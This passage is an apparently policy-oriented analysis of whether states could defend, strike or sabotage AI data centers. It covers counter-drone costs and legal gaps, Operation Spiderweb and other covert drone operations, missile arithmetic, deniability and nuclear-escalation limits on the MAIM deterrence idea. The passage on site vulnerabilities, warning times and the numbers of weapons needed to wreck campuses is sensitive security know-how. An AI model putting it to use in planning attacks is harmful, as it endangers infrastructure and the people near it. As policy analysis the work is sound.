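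The next table estimates the cost of site defenses for AI data centers. The drone column uses a figure from the Congressional Budget Office. Its *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (July 2026) estimates that a layered defense of one military base costs $74 million. The middle column uses the cost of the hypothetical $1 billion air defense battery described earlier. The last column uses the cost of Guam's defenses, which must also stop ballistic missiles.

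| Sites defended | Small drones only | One battery each | Guam-style defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 5 largest | $0.4 billion | $5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| 34, at least half of tracked power | $2.5 billion | $34 billion | $119 billion |
| All 99 that Epoch AI tracks | $7.3 billion | $99 billion | $347 billion |

CBO's cheapest nationwide defense cost $75 billion in 2021, about as much as 21 Guams. Anyone who wants Guam's level of protection for more than a couple of dozen places should therefore at least consider an area defense, though it would be thinner at each place and wouldn't stop ballistic missiles. For cruise missiles alone, a battery at each of the 34 sites is much cheaper. (The comparison is rough. CBO's figure includes 20 years of operation, and the battery price leaves out most of that.)

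It is less clear whether data centers would be among the defended sites. The president's order covers the defense of citizens and "critical infrastructure", according to the Atlantic Council, and Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral, treated data centers as part of the communications and information technology sectors in testimony to Congress. CBO's regional sites could add protection for cities, valuable military facilities or national infrastructure, according to The Washington Times (2026). CNAS (2026) argues that the United States must protect its data centers if it wants to keep its lead in AI, but concedes that ranking the country's assets is hard. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes uninterrupted computing as already a national security priority.

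The Pentagon hasn't published a ranking of what it would defend first. Going by what Guetlein has said, leaders come first, and Berkowitz also stresses the nuclear forces that would retaliate after an attack. An AI campus would then compete with bases, ports and large cities for the remaining defenses. Data centers in northern Virginia might benefit from their proximity to Washington. Those in Ohio or Texas would probably have to wait for the second stage, unless the government came to see a particular AI project as a military asset.

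### Small drones

Drones need a separate defense because the expensive systems suit them poorly. In December 2023 unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights. Guillot testified that the military detected 350 drones over 100 of its installations in 2024, C-UAS Hub reported. He thought the main danger from these flights was surveillance, according to The Watch. Nobody has publicly established who flew most of them, and some were probably hobbyists.

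The military's defenses against drones have improved since then. Northern Command, which Guillot also leads, now has a portable counter-drone kit that it can fly to a base that needs help, and had more on order in the spring of 2026. Early in that year's war with Iran, one of these kits detected and defeated drones over an important American base. Troops on the Mexican border have stopped more than 100 drones.

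CBO's $74 million defense consists of four radars, 12 systems that detect and jam radio links, four launchers for small interceptors, and 16 handheld jammers. Support costs another $5 million a year, and the military might have to replace everything after four or five years. Jammers alone would cost about $13 million per base. But they don't work on drones that navigate by themselves or trail a fiber-optic cable, both of which are now common in Ukraine.

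CBO assumed a base of 25 square miles, about 18 times the area of OpenAI's Texas campus, so a data center would need less equipment, but it would have no more warning time. The radars can detect a small drone a little over six miles away, which gives about six minutes of warning if the drone flies at 62 miles an hour. The warning could be shorter if attackers launch from nearby, as they did in the covert drone operations of 2025.

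A data center's owner could buy most of this equipment but not legally use it. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious crime, and a separate law bans private jamming. Congress has authorized the armed forces to act against drones that threaten some of their facilities, and the Justice and Homeland Security departments have had similar powers for certain sites and events since 2018. The law is restrictive partly because a falling drone, or an interceptor that misses, can hurt people on the ground.

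The exceptions have been growing. In December 2025 Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defense law. It lets state and local police bring down threatening drones if they have federal training and use approved equipment. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced guidance that lets base commanders act against drones beyond the fence line. Neither change lets private companies bring down drones. A company can watch for drones, call the police, and ask a local force to get trained and keep officers at the site. With six minutes' warning, police who have to drive there will usually arrive too late.

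### How urgent is the gap?

Those who want to move fast point to how long defenses take to build. Guetlein's first stage is two years away and his second is nine, and the Chinese cruise missiles that Guillot expects could arrive before both are finished. If Washington waits until those missiles are at sea, it will have no defense against them for years. Russia already has such missiles, and Guillot says its doctrine envisions using conventional cruise missiles against North American critical infrastructure to weaken political will, disrupt troop movements and end a war on terms it can accept. A large data center fits that description reasonably well.

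King, speaking for the skeptics, argued that the certainty of retaliation had deterred the Soviet Union for decades, even though its bombers and missiles could reach the United States, and asked why it wouldn't also deter China. Berkowitz answered that the United States now faces several nuclear-armed rivals instead of one, and that stability shouldn't depend on leaving American society open to attack. He sees missile defense as an addition to retaliation, which would still be available if the defense failed.

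King's argument is strongest for nuclear attack, rather than the conventional strikes considered here. A president would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war because a few conventional missiles had shut down a data center in Texas. But the United States has other ways to retaliate, including conventional strikes on China's data centers, and it is much better equipped for such strikes than China is for strikes on American ones. Very few countries could fire cruise missiles at the American interior from a submarine, so there would be few suspects.

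Drone attacks are harder to deter, because the threat of retaliation works poorly when nobody knows who attacked. Small drones are cheap, many groups can get them, and Guillot says it is difficult to determine who owns them.

Cost comparisons support the same conclusion, though less decisively. A nationwide cruise missile defense at CBO's lowest cost estimate would have to save 11 average sites, worth about $7 billion each, to justify its cost by protecting data centers alone. A $1 billion battery that halved the damage would be worth buying only if the site otherwise had at least about a 29 percent chance of being destroyed. For the $74 million drone defense, the threshold is about 2 percent if drones could destroy the whole site, but 30 percent if they could do only $500 million of damage, which seems more realistic. A smaller system suited to a campus would lower the threshold.

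These figures include only the cost of rebuilding. If the US government believed a training run would decide its rivalry with China, it would value the site far more and might station an air defense battery there even if an attack seemed unlikely. Otherwise, the gap in drone defenses deserves attention first, because more people can exploit it and closing much of it takes trained guards and legal permission rather than a new constellation of satellites.

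## Drones launched from nearby and sabotage teams

An attacker could place people and small drones near a data center before the attack begins. A drone launched from a few kilometers away needs very little range. It also avoids the fighters and long-range missile batteries that a cruise missile has to survive on its way into a country, so it faces only the defenses at the site itself. This option should appeal most to China, since almost none of its conventional missiles can reach the American interior.

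In exchange, the attacker has to recruit or send people, get weapons into the country, and keep the operation secret until the attack, possibly for more than a year. Weapons small enough to hide also carry little explosive.

A plot gets harder to keep secret as more people take part and preparations take longer. The table shows the chance that a plot stays secret if each participant has a 0.1 percent chance per month of giving it away and a single slip exposes everything. Both assumptions are invented.

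| Participants | Over 6 months | Over 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 97% | 91% |
| 70 | 66% | 28% |
| 150 | 41% | 7% |

Sending a team of five to each of thirty campuses would take 150 people. A careful intelligence service would keep the teams from knowing about one another, so it might lose only one team after an arrest. But the arrest could put guards on alert at every other site.

### Operation Spiderweb

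On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with drones launched from inside Russia. The service said it had spent a year and a half preparing the operation, which it called Spiderweb. Ukraine had smuggled in 117 drones, according to FDD's *Israel’s Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’* (2025). One of the bases is in eastern Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. That is about twice as far as the refinery in Tyumen that Ukrainian drones reached later that year.

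Ukraine said it had damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. Outside estimates are much lower. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) counts about a dozen destroyed: seven large Tu-95 bombers, four smaller Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images confirmed 15 losses and that drone footage showed up to 23. American officials thought the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*.

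By Liang's count, Ukraine used about ten drones for each aircraft it destroyed, and all the confirmed losses were at two of the four bases it said it had targeted. This was still a very good result for Ukraine, because the seven Tu-95s lost were about 13 percent of the estimated fleet and Russia no longer builds them.

Russia then moved its bombers, according to *Ukraine's Strikes Put Russia's Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. Russia has also been building shelters. RFE/RL's *The Coverup*, published in November 2026, compares satellite images of two bases in western Russia where jets were parked in the open in 2021 and shelters now stand. Neither base was among the four in Spiderweb, so the shelters are probably a response to Ukraine's whole campaign of drone and missile attacks.

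### Israel's agents inside Iran

Twelve days after Spiderweb, Israel used a similar approach to open its air campaign against Iran. At 3 a.m. on June 13, about 70 commandos inside the country attacked air defense batteries and missile launchers with drones and missiles. ProPublica, which interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials, reports that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had planned the attack for more than a year and trained the commandos for about five months. All of the commandos were Iranians or citizens of third countries. A second group attacked the next day. FDD cites reports that the Mossad had smuggled in parts for hundreds of small drones.

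A senior Israeli official told ProPublica that the agents destroyed every battery the air force had assigned to them. Iranian media said that the infiltrators missed their targets and fled without their equipment. Israel lost no crewed aircraft over Tehran, which fits the Israeli account better, but the Israeli air force was also bombing the defenses that night and had wrecked many of them the previous October. Nobody outside the two governments can say how much the agents contributed. Iran delayed its retaliation after a team hit a single missile launcher. Israeli analysts think the attack caused the delay, apparently because Iran feared that more attackers were hidden near its other launchers.

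After the raids, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that Israelis might launch more drones from ordinary vehicles, according to Israel National News. Iran also arrested hundreds of people it accused of working for Israel.

Israel used its agents mainly to clear the way for aircraft, not to destroy the nuclear program themselves. The aircraft then hit more than a thousand targets. Israeli planners had drawn up a commando raid on Fordo, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, but the head of the Mossad thought it far too risky, and American B-2s bombed the plant instead. The Mossad had been trying to slow the program covertly since the early 2000s and killed at least four scientists between 2010 and 2012, but by 2025 Israel still thought it needed a war.

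### Sabotage in Europe and North America

Spiderweb and the Israeli operation took place during open hostilities, and both attackers soon boasted of them. Sabotage in countries at peace is mostly smaller. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) describes how Russia uses "disposable" agents, people it hires for a job and is willing to lose. Notes from Poland's *Poland is primary focus of Russian sabotage finds international report* (2026) reports that ICCT counted 151 cases of sabotage in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, or about three a month, and thinks the true number is higher. Of the 151 cases, 31 were in Poland.

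The number of Russian sabotage operations in Europe nearly quadrupled from 2023 to 2024 (bne IntelliNews, *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says*, 2026), then fell in 2025 (S&amp;P Global, *What is the outlook for Russia-directed sabotage in Europe?*, 2025). Europe has kept supporting Ukraine throughout, and Edwards and Seidenstein conclude that Russia has so far failed to achieve its main aim (*The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure*, 2025).

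Individual attacks have usually done little damage. In November 2025 saboteurs damaged a railway line in eastern Poland and set off explosives under a freight train. Nobody was hurt, but Poland blamed Russian intelligence and sent 10,000 troops to guard infrastructure, Daily Sabah reported. In September 2026 arsonists set fire to a Starlink satellite ground station south of Warsaw. Its systems were working again the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Poland suspects fire at Starlink station was act of sabotage* (2026).

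Poland blamed Russia for the fire within three weeks, after police in Germany arrested two Turkish suspects (Dazio and Burrows, *Poland blames Starlink sabotage on Russia*, 2026). Turkish police later arrested 85 more people (DCD, *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*, 2026). Russia denies carrying out sabotage in Poland.

In North America the best-known cases are shootings at electrical substations. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took about a month. In December 2022 gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left around 45,000 customers without electricity, some for several days. Investigators have not publicly identified the attackers in either case, and there is no good public evidence that a foreign state was involved.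 A few people can evidently do this kind of damage and escape, but the damage was local and the utilities repaired it within weeks.

### From parked bombers to data centers

Parked aircraft are unusually good targets for small weapons. They have thin skins and may be full of fuel, and one small explosion in the right place can ruin a machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The damage Spiderweb did to Russian bombers therefore doesn't show that a few truckloads of drones could do the same to a data center.

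If each of the 117 drones carried three kilograms of explosive (an assumed figure), the total was about 350 kilograms, less than the warhead of one Tomahawk. By the campaign arithmetic above, wrecking a campus would take 16 Tomahawk-sized hits, or 7,200 kilograms. Matching that would take 2,400 such drones, about twenty times as many as in Spiderweb. Explosive weight is a crude measure because many small charges can do more damage to a soft target than one big one, but most of a campus's value is in chips inside large buildings.

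Shutting down a data center is easier than destroying it, and Ukraine's attacks on Russian data centers show roughly what small warheads can do. On October 8, 2026, a drone strike and a fire shut down a data center in the Ryazan region owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Traffic on Yandex's network fell to around 70 percent of normal, and the company moved the work to its other sites, with some restrictions, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). The next day, drones disabled several modules at a bigger Yandex campus in the Kaluga region, according to *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (The Insider, 2026).

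Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* gives the Kaluga campus's capacity as 63 megawatts, less than half the average for the sites that Epoch AI tracks. The drones disabled only parts of it. In mid-October CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) reported a further strike. These drones may well have flown from Ukraine, in which case they probably carried more explosive than any drone a covert team could easily hide. A nearby team with the same number of drones would therefore probably do less damage.

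Even so, a short interruption might be valuable to an attacker with a narrow aim. By the earlier calculation, destroying 90 percent of China's AI compute in one wave would set the country's hardware back only about two months. A covert attack that idled the leading project's campus for two months would delay that project about as much, at a tiny fraction of the cost, but only if the project depends on that one campus and can't quickly borrow chips elsewhere.

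A surprise attack would also be harder to repeat, because the other campuses would get guards, jammers and closer police attention within days of the first strike. An attacker who wanted to hit thirty sites would have to strike them all on the same night, and would again face the problem of keeping a plot involving 150 people secret.

Other countries may be slower than Russia, the victim, to learn from Spiderweb. Iran was still unprepared twelve days after the attack. Trevithick (2026), in *Glaring Lack Of Investment In Aircraft Shelters Highlighted By B-1B's Sudden Retreat*, criticizes the US Air Force for still parking valuable aircraft in the open sixteen months later. The US had withdrawn the B-1Bs from RAF Fairford, a British base from which American bombers were attacking Iran, after an alleged plot against the base. On September 27, 2026, police arrested five British men outside it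 after a local farmer reported a group behaving suspiciously, according to AFP's *US Pulls Bombers from UK Airbase Amid New Threat* (2026). Two of them will stand trial in November 2027, and prosecutors say the plot was carried out on Iran's behalf, according to Reuters' *Two men to stand trial in UK next year over RAF Fairford* (2026). Iran calls the accusation baseless.

*US removes B-1 bombers from UK base amid security concerns* (Herbst-Bayliss, 2026) reported that the United States sent a dozen B-1s home even though the plot failed. Those twelve aircraft could have carried all 270 missiles in the original thirty-site example. China might therefore do more to protect its own data centers by sending agents against American bombers and tankers than against American data centers.

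### Deniability and damage

Threats of retaliation may not deter a state that expects to hide its role in an attack on AI projects, according to Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). But he argues that attacks small or subtle enough to conceal or deny may achieve less, which makes them less worth attempting. Because the American AI sector is so extensive, he writes, crippling it by physical attack would take more than "a few low-casualty pinpricks".

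The European cases mostly support him, but the Nord Stream sabotage is a large exception. In September 2022 explosions broke three of the four pipes of Nord Stream 1 and 2, two gas pipelines from Russia to Germany. European officials first suspected Russia, and evidence of a possible Ukrainian operation came out only a year later, according to ACLED, which tracks political violence. So an attack can do enormous damage and still leave the culprit in doubt for a long time. The culprit was harder to identify partly because the pipes lay unguarded on the seabed, where there were no witnesses. A drone attack on a data center would probably be easier to trace, because the site has cameras, staff and neighbors, and the drones would leave wreckage.

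There would also be few suspects if the target was a leading AI project, though perhaps more in the United States than in China. Many American towns oppose new data centers, so investigators would have to consider domestic extremists, and a foreign intelligence service could try to make its attack look like theirs. A fire that looked like an accident would be easier to deny than a drone attack, but four such fires at the same company in a year would look deliberate.

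Deniability is also hard to reconcile with MAIM, which deters a state only if the state expects its rival to respond with sabotage. If the rival hides its role completely, the victim may blame a faulty transformer and carry on, but any hint of responsibility gives the victim someone to retaliate against. Mueller advises states not to try secret attacks on a serious rival unless they are confident of the benefit and ready for exposure or escalation.

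### American openness and Chinese control

Sabotage teams and drone operators would find it much easier to work in the United States than in China. People in the United States can travel across the country, buy land, and own guns and drones with little official attention, and companies can't legally shoot down a drone over their own data centers. China has dense camera networks, strict gun control and real-name registration for drones, and foreigners have to register where they stay. A stranger in a small town near one of the western computing hubs would probably attract notice. Between 2010 and 2012, China reportedly killed or jailed well over a dozen of the CIA's informants, which suggests that keeping dozens of agents there for a year would be hard.

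The conditions that helped Israel in Iran are also weaker in China. Israeli officials told ProPublica that the regime's unpopularity made recruiting easier, that about 40 percent of Iranians belong to ethnic minorities, and that smuggling is widespread along the country's borders. Minorities make up about 9 percent of China's population. There is little sign that American intelligence could recruit teams of armed agents in China, even though many Chinese people dislike their government.

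China could use people who aren't Chinese citizens to carry out attacks in the United States. The suspects in the Starlink fire are Turkish and those at Fairford are British, so a state can apparently hire people who have no connection to it. American police who watched only for Chinese nationals would miss much of the threat.

On balance, this option favors China, which could use it to attack sites in Texas or Ohio that its conventional missiles can't reach. The United States needs it less because it has bombers and submarines, and would find it harder to carry out. But China's advantage is limited because American AI compute is spread over dozens of campuses, and if investigators traced an attack to China, the United States could retaliate with weapons that China can't match at that distance.

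Mueller also suggests that Chinese leaders might prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them. In that case an agent inside an AI company would be worth far more as a spy than as a saboteur, since a bombing would set off a hunt for every other agent in the industry.

In a war over Taiwan, China would have less reason to hide its role, and agents already in place could attack openly on the first day. But China would have to divide those agents between data centers and targets that matter more to the fighting, such as air bases, ports and the electric grid.

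## What analysts conclude about practicality

Most of the analysts who have judged whether strikes on AI data centers would work were asking whether the threat of attack could deter a country from racing to superintelligence. Few of them counted missiles or measured distances. The analysts disagree about the number of targets, whether an attacker could keep striking, the danger of nuclear war, and whether a threat can deter a rival even if carrying it out would probably fail.

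### What CNAS recommended

Stokes's report, which CNAS published on August 27, 2026, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, already exists or is about to. One of its nine recommendations is that the US government hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends putting AGI on the agenda for talks with China and preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. Holding the exercise would not commit the government to bombing, and the participants might well conclude that bombing wouldn't work.

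The body of the report discusses strikes. According to the original news story, in the South China Morning Post, Stokes wants the government to consider attacking the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before the AGI is finished. Agencies would have to decide which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes the report as calling this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Wilkins adds that Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

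Stokes spoke about preparation at an online event on September 3, saying that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) don't distinguish between planning an exercise and planning an attack.

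The report also contains an argument against striking, which is that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power and might sometimes fail. If that is right, the United States could probably wait to respond until after China developed AGI, and would have less reason to start a war beforehand.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the South China Morning Post that bombing data centers over how China might use them in the future would be reckless. Hu Xijin, a former chief editor in China's state media, threatened that China would answer such an attack by firing missiles at the American homeland, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Hu doesn't speak for the government. But China's DF-27 missile can reach the northwestern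 corner of the contiguous states at most, so to strike the rest, China would have to fire missiles that normally carry nuclear warheads.

### How many targets?

The RAND analyst Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He therefore considers the threat behind MAIM not credible. MAIM's defenders think the targets are few and easy to hit. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier AI needs data centers so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Another defender, commenting on an essay critical of the original paper, calls states "fully militarily capable" of crippling any project that depends on vast, centralized compute.

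Mazarr considers a whole industry rather than the single project the defenders have in mind. An industry has many possible targets, and Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues includes laboratories, chip foundries, power plants and the researchers themselves among them. A single project may depend on just one campus or a few.

The earlier campaign arithmetic suggests that Mazarr is right about China but overstates the case for the United States. With 90 percent reliability, 90 percent accuracy and half the missiles getting through, an attacker needs about 740 missiles to score 300 hits. The United States has roughly 3,300 Tomahawks and JASSM-ERs left, so it could hit 300 small targets an average of once each if they were all close enough to the sea. It could not wreck 300 campuses, because each would require 16 hits and the total would be nearly 12,000 missiles. China could not do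 either, because it has almost no conventional missiles that can reach the contiguous United States.

Mueller's remark about "low-casualty pinpricks" concerns the whole American AI sector too. He doesn't say that a small attack on one project would fail.

The number of targets shrinks further if the United States and China are on the same side. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in TIME that countries in a moratorium on advanced AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A country outside such an agreement might have one large data center and weak air defenses, and a strike on it would then resemble Israel's raids on Iran more than a strike on China.

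### Delay or denial?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from MIRI's governance team, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the harm from retaliation would outweigh the benefits of success. MAIM relies mainly on denial, but MIRI thinks sabotage can only delay a project, because an attacker can't hit enough of the hardware with conventional weapons and the developer can restart from a saved copy of its model.

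The essay's evidence for this is thin. It notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. It also describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides but did not stop them. The essay reports no game so far in which spying, hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development, but acknowledges that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the games' designers assume about damage and repairs.

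Wildeford and Delaney reach a similar conclusion in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data center, move its training run elsewhere, or spread the run over many places. They add that a sufficiently determined military project could go underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja set a lower bar. They want MAIM to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. They say most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years. If so, a delay of several months could matter a great deal. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests counting attacks as successful if they set the rival back at least six months.

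At China's official growth rate, an attacker would have to destroy about 57 percent of the country's compute in a single wave for China to need six months to regain what it had. The United States would find that hard, because the sites on Epoch AI's public list hold much less than that share. If a Chinese AI project wasn't going to need its full computing power for another two years, the same wave would delay it by little more than a month. An attacker that could keep striking would need to hold China's compute only 36 percent below where it would otherwise be, but for as long as it wanted the delay to last.

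MIRI suggests setting the red line for state action earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, long before anyone has a dangerous model. This fits the strike-and-delay model described above, in which early attacks on chip factories cause much longer delays than attacks on data centers. The political difficulty is that a government would have to threaten war over a half-built factory, when it had the least evidence that the AI would ever be dangerous.

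### Nuclear escalation as a practical limit

A president could have enough missiles for a strike and still decide against it because China might retaliate with nuclear weapons. The same risk limits the size of an attack, the choice of targets and the number of times the attacker can repeat it.

James Fearon, in another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, argues that even AGI would give a country only limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival. If the issue is important enough, the rival can raise the risk of nuclear war or use a few nuclear weapons in response. Mueller thinks nuclear arsenals do much to discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure in either country. He is certain that some attacks are too small or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, but says neither side is likely to know in advance exactly where the threshold lies. A cautious attacker therefore has to stay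 well below it.

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. That makes a nuclear response to conventional bombing less likely, but China might not keep the promise if the bombing was also destroying its ability to retaliate.

#### Defenses that protect more than data centers

Suppressing Chinese air defenses would save the United States more missiles than any other measure, but it may also be the most likely way to start a nuclear crisis. Some of the radars, command posts and communication lines that help China fight off bombers probably also help it detect a nuclear attack and give orders to its missile crews. The extent of the overlap is secret. If the United States disabled this shared equipment, Chinese leaders would find it harder to tell a raid on data centers from the start of an attack meant to disarm China. They would also know that they could not recover any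 nuclear missiles destroyed on the ground.

A cautious president might therefore forbid attacks on some of the radars and accept that fewer weapons would get through. In the earlier example, wrecking thirty campuses took 1,190 missiles if 50 percent got through and 2,960 if 20 percent did. If sparing the radars lowered the rate that much, the United States would need about 1,800 more missiles, which is more than half of its remaining Tomahawks and JASSM-ERs.

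#### Missile fields near computing hubs

The silo fields in Gansu and Inner Mongolia may be far from the data centers there, since both regions are large (Gansu is about 1,600 kilometers long). But a hypersonic glide weapon covers 500 kilometers in about five minutes, so the distance would give Chinese officers little extra time to tell which one was the target.

American bombers pose a similar problem, though they fly more slowly. The B-2, the main American weapon for striking China's far west, can carry both nuclear and conventional bombs, and the B-21 will be able to as well. If Chinese radar operators detected a few of these aircraft over Inner Mongolia, they could not tell whether the bombs on board were nuclear.

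Delaney suggests that countries that want MAIM to work should build data centers in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. China's western hubs only partly fit this advice, because they are away from the crowded coast but some are in the same regions as the country's nuclear missiles.

#### Repeating the risk

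A sustained campaign would delay an AI project the most, but it would also create the most chances for a nuclear war to start, and even a small risk from each wave of strikes adds up. If each wave had a 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear war (an invented figure), monthly waves for two years would have a 38 percent chance. The real risk would change from wave to wave. It might fall as China learned that the attacks were conventional, or rise as China lost more radars and became less patient.

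### Have limited strikes stayed limited?

The case against this pessimism is that nuclear powers have fought each other several times without using nuclear weapons.

| Years | Countries | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950–1953 | Soviet Union and United States | Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft over Korea |
| 1969 | China and Soviet Union | Troops fought over islands and land on the border |
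| 1999 | India and Pakistan | India bombed Pakistani forces that had crossed into Indian-held Kashmir |
| 2019 | India and Pakistan | India bombed a site in Pakistan, which retaliated and shot down an Indian jet |
| 2025 | India and Pakistan | Four days of missile and drone strikes, including on air bases |

Nuclear powers have also not used nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries that attacked them. Russia has not used them against Ukraine, and Israel, which almost certainly has a nuclear arsenal, has not used them against Iran.

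In several of the wars between nuclear powers, leaders worked to keep the fighting small. During its 1999 war with Pakistan, India ordered its pilots to stay on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir, although this made the bombing harder. In 2019, Pakistan returned a captured Indian pilot within days. American and Chinese leaders might do the same, for example by limiting a strike to one data center campus and opening a line of communication at once.

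These cases are encouraging, but they don't show that the risk is low. Even if each war carried a 45 percent risk of nuclear use, five in a row would still pass without it about one time in twenty. Nobody seriously thinks the risk was that high, but the record alone can't rule it out. Most of the fighting was also over borders or disputed territory, and in 2025 outside governments, including the American one, pressed both sides to stop. No outside power could press the United States and China nearly as hard.

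The stakes are the bigger difference. The usual argument for bombing an AI project is that the project might let its owner dominate every rival. If Chinese leaders believe that about their own project, they have as much reason to fight for it as the United States has to destroy it. If both governments think AI is merely useful, an attack would probably stay limited, but neither would have much reason to launch one.

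Delaney thinks gradual escalation could reduce the danger. In the version he considers, China would start with hacking and small-scale sabotage, which would show the United States where China's limits were and leave time for a deal. This makes sense as diplomacy, but it weakens the military plan because a first strike is most likely to succeed when the defender isn't expecting it. A month of visible escalation would give companies time to copy their models abroad and the army time to move air defense batteries towards the campuses.

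*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes in its abstract that the probability of war over AGI is low in absolute terms, but relatively higher if a country is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to prevent one. This is worrying because, if the United States gets AGI first, the country with the stronger motive to strike will also have nearly all the long-range conventional weapons.

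### Can a threat deter if the attack might fail?

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a rival that kept racing despite the threat, because the rival would have to spend money and effort on protecting its project, and its refusal to back down would reveal its intentions. In the same essay, they quote three RAND researchers, including Mueller and Mazarr, who reply that a country gains little by giving in, because stopping would mean losing its AI program and a maiming attack could do no worse.

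A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose that finishing the project is worth *V* to a country, its rival attacks with probability *c*, and an attack stops the project with probability *s* and does other damage worth *K*. Then racing is worth

(1 − *cs*) × *V* − *cK*

and the country stops only if stopping is worth more. In the table, *V* is 100, the rival attacks half the time, and an attack stops the project only 40 percent of the time. These figures are all invented.

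| Situation | Other damage (*K*) | Value of racing | Value of stopping | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rival keeps developing AI | 20 | 70 | 0 | Race |
| Both countries stop | 20 | 70 | 75 | Stop |
| The rival keeps developing AI but threatens heavy punishment | 200 | −20 | 0 | Stop |

The first row illustrates RAND's objection. The second supports Hendrycks and Khoja, since without any threat, racing would be worth 100 and the country would refuse the deal. Even an attack that would probably fail can persuade the country to accept, but only if it gets something for stopping. The third row shows the outcome MIRI fears. If delaying the project isn't enough to deter a country that expects to dominate the world, the attacker has to threaten other targets, which makes a wider war more likely.

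The country making the threat still needs some real ability to do damage. If an attack had no chance of stopping the project, racing in the second row would be worth 90, and the country running the project would race. China is roughly in this position if it relies on conventional missiles against Texas or Ohio. It would have to threaten hacking and sabotage instead, or an attack so large that it risked nuclear war.

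The threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can deter attacks on its AI projects by threatening to retaliate. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same policy to argue that vague threats work, since no rival has tested how much damage to American infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response. Both arguments are reasonable, but together they weaken the case for MAIM, because if a vague nuclear threat protects the American power grid, it probably protects American data centers too.

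Intelligence is another weak point. MIRI notes that a country is supposed to threaten an attack to get inspections of its rival's AI projects, but without inspections it may not know when to attack. Progress may also come in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can keep clarifying their limits through talks, and that large numbers of AIs designing their own successors would be a clear enough violation. Spies might well notice such an effort, but they would also have to find out which data center campuses it was running on.

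Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The second estimate covers everything from hacking to nuclear explosions, so it is little help in judging missile strikes. If China had only its present conventional weapons and its chance of causing a six-month delay fell to 5 percent (an invented figure), the overall chance would be about 2 percent.

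### Resilience instead of threats

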